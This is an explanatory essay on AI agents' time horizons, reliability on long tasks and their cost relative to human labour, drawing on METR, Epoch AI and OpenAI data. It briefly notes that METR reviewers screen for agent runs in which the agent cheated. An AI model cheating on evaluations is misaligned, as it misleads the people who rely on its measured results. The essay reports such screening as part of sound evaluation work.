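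The software around a model can also change how quickly its performance declines as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which events have to follow from one another. With 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth of what it did on short sequences. Its performance declined much less when it ran inside Codex. The limit on computation per pass is the same in both cases, so it can't account for the difference.

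To isolate the effect of a longer context, researchers have to keep the task and the quality of the history the same. The tests on whole document collections changed the task, because larger collections also required the model to find and combine more facts. Sinha and colleagues' test with a fully correct history isolates the effect better, and it found only a small effect for the largest models over 100 turns. But those turns were very short, so the result may not apply to contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Meyerson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yufeng Du and others, which found that a longer context lowers accuracy even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly.

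Guo and colleagues cut Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 and found the same horizon of about 28 steps. But the reasoning was much shorter than 8,000 tokens, so this only shows that unused space in the window makes no difference.

A reminder added to help an agent also lengthens its context, which may cancel out some of the benefit. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) therefore compares added information with irrelevant text. It also reports that the model did not lose count when it wrote the counter out. In another study, with 196 dependent tool calls, models lost count of the rounds when they had to keep track implicitly.

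### Which mistakes can checking repair?

Voting and checking cannot make up for a lack of serial depth. If a model has to predict row 1,000 of Rule 110 in a single pass, it will mostly guess, and voting among its guesses will not make the answer reliable. A checker might reject the wrong answers, but something else has to produce the right one. Once a model writes its steps down, the bound on each pass no longer explains why it fails late in a task like Sinha and colleagues' test, where the 500th addition is no harder than the first.

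Such slips are the easiest to repair. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, and a test catches 90% of its mistakes and never rejects correct work. If the agent tries again whenever the test fails, and each attempt is independent, about one accepted step in 1,000 is wrong. The agent then has an even chance of completing about 690 steps without an error, compared with 69 without the test. The extra attempts add about 1% to the work, not counting the tests themselves.

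A misunderstanding is harder to catch because the agent is likely to repeat it. If an agent misreads what a customer wants, ten copies of the same model may misread it in the same way, and any tests they write will contain the same error. The agent needs outside evidence, such as a test someone else wrote or an answer from the customer. For some work no quick check exists, such as confirming that a route is the shortest one connecting a set of cities.

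An agent can undo a bad edit to a program after a test fails, but it can't take back an email or restore a deleted database that has no backup. Irreversible actions like these have to be checked beforehand, and a high success rate on reversible work is weak evidence of how safely an agent will handle them.

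## How long a task AI agents can now finish

Agents can now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a week or more, but their record on ordinary work is weaker. The best-known evidence is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated it for many leading models since March 2025.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled people to do it. They have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, the fields that most of the tasks come from. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task.

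METR thinks these times are probably too long, because its contractors don't know the project as well as someone who works on it every day. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Leaving out failed attempts could make the times too short if only the fastest people finish a task.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and they check that it had enough tokens to do the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

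P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, T is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the formula gives one half. For an 80% chance of success, (t / T)^b has to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is T divided by 4^(1/b).

METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, were 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply that b is about 0.58, which gives the rest of the curve:

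| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The curve averages over many tasks, and an agent's success depends heavily on the particular task, even among tasks of similar length. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

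### The trend since 2019

METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, even if every horizon estimate were ten times too long, agents would reach any given length only about 23 months later than forecast.

In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tests called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The new estimates included these:

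| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

METR calculates the intervals by drawing many random samples from its groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the agent's attempts, and recalculating the horizon for each one. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, so its later figures for these models differ somewhat.

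On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old ones. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. Part of the difference between the old and new trends comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

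The evidence was weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest and estimated the times for the others. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its success rate fell to one half. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

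Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a major METR update published on 20 November, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", a problem the warning in May also acknowledged. The new task set includes tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

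The earlier estimates fit this rate. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about elevenfold between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, doubling every 3.7 months. But the two models' horizons come from different sets of tasks, and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

The agents did worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the update. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their test designs have improved somewhat. METR rated some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain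 hard to establish.

### How much do the horizons tell us?

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low standard. He argues that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a 50% horizon doesn't measure. Asked about higher reliability, METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the same at higher levels. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

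METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Mythos Preview's reached four hours in early 2026, about nine times as long, according to a chart reproduced in Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. That comparison probably overstates the progress, since Opus 4.5 did no better than older models at the 80% level. Still, it suggests that the gains aren't confined to tasks on which agents fail half the time.

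Marcus also thinks that much of the recent progress comes from tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check results, rather than from the models themselves. This makes little difference to the argument about bounded passes, because agents normally have such tools.

The tasks' lack of realism is a more serious problem. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them contrived and says that METR timed too few people, and that those people were unrepresentative. He points to differences from real work that METR listed in its first paper: a program can score every task automatically, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well agents handle irreversible actions.

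METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It has found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but the horizons varied widely, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

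These objections weaken claims about how long a job an agent can do in an ordinary workplace. They matter less for the rate of progress, because an error that multiplies every task's estimated length by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task does change the doubling time. For example, if a tenfold increase in METR's estimates corresponded to only a fivefold increase in real working time, the doubling time would be about five months instead of 3.6, which is still fast.

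### Weeks of work on a large budget

Many coding tests give an agent only $1 to $10 worth of computation, even for a task that would take a person weeks. An agent may fail such a test only because it used up its budget. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test developed with METR, allows much longer attempts.

In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, see its output, and read the documentation and some example tests, but it has no internet access. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. Epoch hides about a third of the tests on average, so an agent can't succeed by storing a list of the right answers.

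Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The original has about 16,000 lines of code, and Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for changing dates, so the task remains unsolved under the strict rule that every test must pass. Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

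At the 200 tokens a second used in earlier examples, a 14-hour run allows about ten million passes. For its current leaderboard, Epoch allows up to seven days and ten billion tokens per attempt. A single agent writing 200 tokens a second could write only about 120 million tokens in seven days, so almost all of the token budget would be used for re-reading, even though the agents use compaction.

The leaderboard covers 15 of the 25 programs, leaving out the small ones. Agents write each program in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, and get three attempts at each of the resulting 30 tasks. Epoch says the test is not fully solved.

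The models may have seen the original programs in training, since most of the code is public. Epoch checked for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch can't rule out that it helped.

MirrorCode also suits agents unusually well. The original program defines exactly what the new one should do, and the agent can run the visible tests any number of times. Random slips are easiest to repair under these conditions. The jobs may also be less serial than their length suggests, because many of gotree's 40 commands can probably be written with little knowledge of the others. Still, the results show that an agent can keep a large project coherent through millions of passes and many rounds of compaction.

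Developers have reported even larger projects. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents over eight days. The system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen, file storage and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. Because so many sub-agents worked in parallel, we can infer little from the eight days about how much of the work had to happen in order.

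Long runs have also produced new mathematics. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. The proof had no existing version to copy, unlike a rebuilt program. But mathematics shares MirrorCode's main advantage, automatic checking, because the proof checker Lean can confirm whether an argument is correct.

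### Success on ordinary work

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents complete tasks set by the companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released in November 2026, gives estimated success rates for research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. The last two rows below show rough time horizons, calculated by drawing a logistic curve through these rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges of task length.

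| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than in METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% estimate is less certain because it lies far below the task lengths used in the calculation, but it suggests that agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

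OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). People who learn what agents are good at will stop giving them hopeless tasks, which raises the success rate, but they may also assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which lowers it.

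Agents' success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

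In OpenAI's data for January to July, more than half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Infobae reports that two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once during busy periods. Much of the growth in agent use therefore comes from parallel work, which doesn't require any one agent to work reliably for longer.

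Naam argues that such data show how badly the benchmarks overstate what agents can do. He estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already partly adjusted for unclear or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. The horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times longer than his estimates. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

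Part of this gap arises because the two sides measure human time differently. METR's contractors are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might work up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would shrink the gap to a factor of about three or four, which is still large. Naam is right that METR's figures don't measure the length of job an agent can take over in a real company.

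The 80% comparison also makes the gap look larger than a 50% comparison would, because every assignment that fails for reasons unrelated to its length counts against the agent. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon on clear assignments is a quarter of its 50% horizon, but 15% of all assignments are too vague for anyone to complete. The agent then needs to succeed on 94% of the clear ones to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon falls to a sixteenth of its 50% horizon on clear assignments, although the agent is no worse. Naam tried to correct for this effect, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but his result depends on how many failures he attributes to bad assignments.

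Real assignments are often vague, so a low success rate matters to people who delegate work, whatever its cause. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes tests on its own staff's work. Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to analyse data and write an article about the results. The article looked acceptable at first, but even after two rounds of feedback it had so many problems of style and accuracy that a staff member would have preferred to start again. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, moved part of an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack but struggled with the footnotes. The staff member gave AI a 5% chance of writing a usable article by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. Both tests used models that are now about a year old.

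Progress on paid freelance work has been much faster than those forecasts might suggest. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that clients paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as what a professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still fails on most projects, so it is far from replacing a freelancer. But because people, not automatic tests, judge the work, the rise is unlikely to reflect only progress on tidy test questions.

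These success rates don't measure whether an agent is worth its price. METR measures that separately, using what it calls an expenditure horizon, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains.

### What would a hard limit look like?

If fixed computation per pass limits how long a task agents can finish, they should fail at almost every task longer than that limit, and a larger budget should not help. The limit should rise only when developers build models that do more in each pass.

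Time horizons have grown far too much for additional layers to explain. The horizon grew almost 700-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to a working week for GPT-6 Astra. If it were proportional to the number of layers, a model that once needed 80 layers would now need about 55,000. A pass that took five milliseconds would then take more than three seconds, and models would write far more slowly than they do. Fable 5.2 produces text up to 30% faster than the model before it, according to Hindustan Times. The improvement must come mostly from how models use their passes and from the tools and software around them.

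The logistic curves also decline gradually with task length. This is consistent with longer tasks offering more chances to fail, but an average over many tasks would also be smooth if each task had its own sharp threshold, below which a model always failed. GPT-5's results fit this second explanation quite well, since it always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third. The thresholds could reflect missing knowledge, a misleading instruction or too much serial work, and we can't tell which from human working time.

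METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve to the growth in time horizons but found no sign of a slowdown that would justify one. It also noted that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different estimates of where growth will stop. A plateau could therefore still come, but we couldn't predict when from these data.

The closest result to a plateau is the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI, which stayed at about 15 minutes. But success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled over the same months, and a shortage of computation should affect the longest tasks first. Agents also had 79% success at monitoring a training run and only 25% at writing code for finished models. A computation limit is unlikely to explain that gap, since agents can use as many passes as they need for either task. Unclear instructions, missing background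 and poor judgment are more likely explanations. They are also more likely to explain the results on METR's philosophical arguments, which a model can read and score without a long chain of dependent steps.

A more direct test would give the same agent the same long task with increasingly large budgets. If success stopped rising while the agent still had time, tools and room to write, researchers could check the remaining failures for steps the model can't do in a single pass. Epoch came close to this with MirrorCode when it raised the budget for most programs from one billion to ten billion tokens for the leaderboard. But Epoch also changed the mix of programs and languages and added a time limit, so comparing the old and new scores can't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

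## What long tasks cost compared with human labour

An agent may be able to do a task but cost too much to be worth using. People who argue that long tasks are too expensive for agents may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that longer tasks cost more in total, which is equally true of people, since a week of an engineer's time costs five times as much as a day. A stronger claim is that an agent's cost per hour of human work replaced rises as tasks get longer, so that beyond some length a person is cheaper. The strongest is that this hourly cost also rises with each generation of models, which would mean that companies are achieving longer time horizons partly by spending more and more money.

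### Ord's hourly rates

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) provides the best-known evidence for the two stronger claims. If time horizons triple in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly rate stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, agents become less competitive with people even as they become able to do more.

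Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's 50% horizon rises with the budget allowed for each task. He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR often keeps a model running long after its results have stopped improving. He divided the budget by the horizon to get an hourly rate. For each model, he found the point where this rate was lowest and a later point where a 10% larger budget lengthened the horizon by only 1%.

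The lowest rates ranged from $0.40 per human hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for o3. Human engineers cost about $120. But the rates rose steeply as models approached their limits. Grok 4's reached $13 at the start of its plateau, and the OpenAI models became as expensive as people or more so:

| Model | Time horizon | Cost per human hour | Implied budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
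| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

On these figures, GPT-5 needed about 25 times the budget to make its horizon 2.7 times longer. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and he expected real uses of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

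Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the data. METR had apparently estimated the OpenAI models' costs from those of o1, an older and expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower. Some models also submitted their answers only when the budget had almost run out, which distorted the ends of their curves. Ord had data on only a few models, all from 2025 or earlier, and he did not plot the hourly rate against release date, so his evidence for the claim about generations is indirect.

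### A budget is not a bill

METR's records of individual runs point to much lower costs. The budget in the chart is a maximum that applies to every task, and an agent can finish most tasks for far less. The 50% horizon also depends on tasks much longer than the horizon. If a larger budget lets an agent complete a few eight-hour tasks, the fitted curve shifts and the horizon might rise from one hour to two. Ord's method then divides the budget that the eight-hour tasks needed by two hours.

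GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but judging by the chart, the model needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

Judging by token counts and list prices, a frontier model's successful run on a task near its 50% time horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would have cost. This share did not rise with successive frontier models. Tight budgets slowed the growth of the time horizon only slightly. It has doubled about every three months since 2024 even when a run counts as a success only if it costs less than 1/32 of the human cost.

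These results are strong evidence against the claim that each generation is worse value. They are weaker evidence about long tasks in general, because agents probably succeed on the tasks that happen to be cheap, and nobody knows what it would have cost to complete the ones they failed. Including failed runs raises the typical cost noticeably for o1 and o3 but still produces no upward trend. The one very long task with a published cost, Claude Opus 4.7's near-complete rebuild of gotree, was also cheap at $251, or between $0.37 and $3.14 for each hour the work would take a human.

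Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a higher cost per task doesn't necessarily mean AI has become more expensive relative to human labour. If an old model costs $3 on a one-hour task and a new one costs $30 on a ten-hour task, the hourly cost hasn't changed, and a person would also charge ten times as much for the longer task. It is more worrying if a model improves by spending a larger share of what a person would cost, because that can't continue once the model costs as much as the person.

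Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, though some of the advances behind that year's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably relied on much more computation relative to human cost. Because the article's graphs use invented numbers, it clarifies what to measure but doesn't settle the question. The ratio of computation cost to human cost could also differ for vaguely specified work, where an agent may use many tokens exploring approaches that an experienced colleague would rule out at once.

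### How fast the same task gets cheaper

Ord compared models that were among the best available when they came out, and a buyer who can wait pays less for the same capability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five at an annual rate.

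The cost falls as developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, newer models often reach an answer in fewer tokens, and better software and chips make each pass cheaper. If the first agent to complete some project costs $50,000 to run, the same project would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the fastest rate of decline in Epoch AI's range. At the slowest rate, it would cost $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two.

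Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in general use. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as agents, however developers train them.

METR's review of ways to measure agents quotes a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that the cost of a fixed capability falls dramatically while the cost of frontier performance keeps rising. The review also cites a study by Jessica McFadyen and others, which found that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks and completing them more reliably, and less by becoming more efficient. So a task that only the newest model can finish may be expensive at first, and the price depends on how long a buyer is willing to wait.

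### How much improvement a budget buys

Time horizons are based on tasks that an agent either passes or fails, but in research and engineering, more money often buys a somewhat better result. For this kind of work, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

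METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR asked two prolific contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. They estimated about 140 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a Claude model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. After METR scaled these estimates up to match the contributors' own, they came to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 of human labour for each 1%.

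METR then ran six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent had up to five days and constant access to 32 H100s. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when rechecked, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

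A person with $3,300 would be expected to gain about 1.3%, so Opus 4.8 must have gained about that much by the time it had spent the same amount. The rest of its budget added only about 0.2 percentage points. A person with $10,000 would be expected to gain 4%.

The price of tokens explains little of this, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would make each gain cheaper but probably wouldn't increase the largest speedup an agent could find. The main problem was that the agents ran short of good ideas. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which were different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to accept and praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but some of the other changes would have worked only for this exact target.

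The dollar figures are sensitive to the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost may be well above $2,500, because the estimate leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records and the 500 or so hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. A higher human cost would lengthen the agents' horizons. But even $14,400 is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest.

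Newer models may do better. The Decoder notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer computing steps on average for similar performance, but that saving wouldn't help much if the agents lack ideas. On ARC-AGI-3, a more relevant test in which a model has to work out unfamiliar games without instructions, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%.

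METR also tested agents only without human help. If an agent made the cheap early gains and a person then took over, the work could cost less than if either did it alone. This may become the normal way to use agents on long projects, and an expenditure horizon doesn't measure its value.

### Paying for failed attempts

The cost of a successful run leaves out the failures that came before it. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. The average cost of a success is then

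c / p

METR credits this measure to Mehmet Hamza Erol and others, who call it the cost-of-pass. They also compare each task's cost-of-pass with the price of a human expert and assign the task to whichever is cheaper.

Under the half-life model, with its constant failure rate, the chance of success halves with each additional half-life. The average number of attempts is therefore

2^(t / T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the half-life. A task five half-lives long needs 32 attempts on average. If the agent discovers its failures only at the end, it does 160 half-lives' worth of work to finish a job of five. If it notices each failure at once and starts again, the total is about 45.

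Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, concludes from such a model that there is a sharp limit on the length of tasks for which agents are worth using. Human cost grows in proportion to a task's length, while an agent's cost per success grows exponentially, so lower prices barely move the limit. Suppose an agent costs $4 for each human hour of work it attempts, and a person costs $120 an hour. The agent's average cost per success equals the human cost when 2^(t / T) = 30, at a task length of 4.9 half-lives. Halving the agent's price adds only one half-life to the limit. Improving reliability helps far more, as raising the half-life from one hour to ten raises the limit from 4.9 hours to 49.

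This reasoning holds if every failure sends the agent back to the start. But most long jobs can be divided, and an agent that saves its work after each part only has to repeat the part that failed. If it splits the task into k equal parts and checks each one, every part needs 2^(t / (k × T)) attempts on average.

The next table applies this to a five-hour task, with a half-life of one hour and the same prices. A person would charge $600. The third column assumes an automatic test checks each part at no cost. The last column assumes a person spends 15 minutes on each check, which costs $30 per check.

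| Parts | Average attempts per part | Cost with automatic checks | Cost with human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | $640 | $1,600 |
| 2 | 5.7 | $113 | $453 |
| 5 | 2 | $40 | $340 |
| 20 | 1.2 | $24 | $737 |

An agent costs slightly more than a person if it does the whole job in one go, but a fifteenth as much if the job is divided into five parts with automatic checks. The same division still saves money when people do the checks, but checking then makes up nearly all of the cost, and very frequent checks cost more than doing the job by hand. Checking a small part might take less than the 15 minutes assumed here. For many long tasks, the total cost will depend more on verification than on token prices.

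If the failure rate falls during a task, the total cost of retries is also lower. With the Weibull curve that Ord now favours, and its typical value of k = 0.6, a task five times as long as the 50% horizon needs about six attempts, compared with 32 if the failure rate is constant.

Both calculations assume that each new attempt has an independent chance of succeeding. If an agent fails a task every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, the cost per success has no upper limit. Even when retries help, the success rate can rise slowly. METR cites AlphaCode, an older programming system, which solved close to 0% of problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

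Retrying also depends on recognising a correct answer. Bradley Brown and others, also cited in METR's review, found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. But in fields without automatic checks, the usual ways of choosing the best attempt stopped improving after several hundred attempts, so they missed correct answers that the extra computation had produced.

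### What companies now spend on agents

Some researchers already use computation that costs more than their own time would. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, which it bases on pay for a junior AI researcher, an eight-hour day costs $1,200.

Spending has also grown quickly. OpenAI reported a median of just over $600 a day in mid-August, and TechRadar reported $1,500 for September. All these figures use the prices customers pay, so they probably overstate what the agents cost OpenAI to run.

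Much of the extra money pays for more work, so the rise doesn't show that tasks of a given length have become more expensive. OpenAI's agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of continuous work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's figures don't give a cost per finished task, which makes it harder to judge whether the work is worth the price. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answers were that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff to keep their agents for three months. These are opinions from people who don't pay for the agents, but they suggest that the agents do a lot of useful work.

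Companies that pay the full price have been more cautious. IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped what each employee could spend. The consultancy Gartner projects that AI coding could cost more than an average developer's salary by 2028. Meanwhile, a token price index cited in the same article fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. Total spending won't fall, however, if companies respond to lower prices by using many more tokens.

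The supply of chips limits how much agent work the world can buy. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of all AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, a pace it expects to slow. Time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year. If computation per task grew in proportion to task length, running the same number of tasks at the horizon would take ten times as much computation each year, roughly twice the growth in chip capacity. Models that need less computation for the same work could make up the difference. Otherwise, companies will have to run fewer of the longest tasks or pay more for them.
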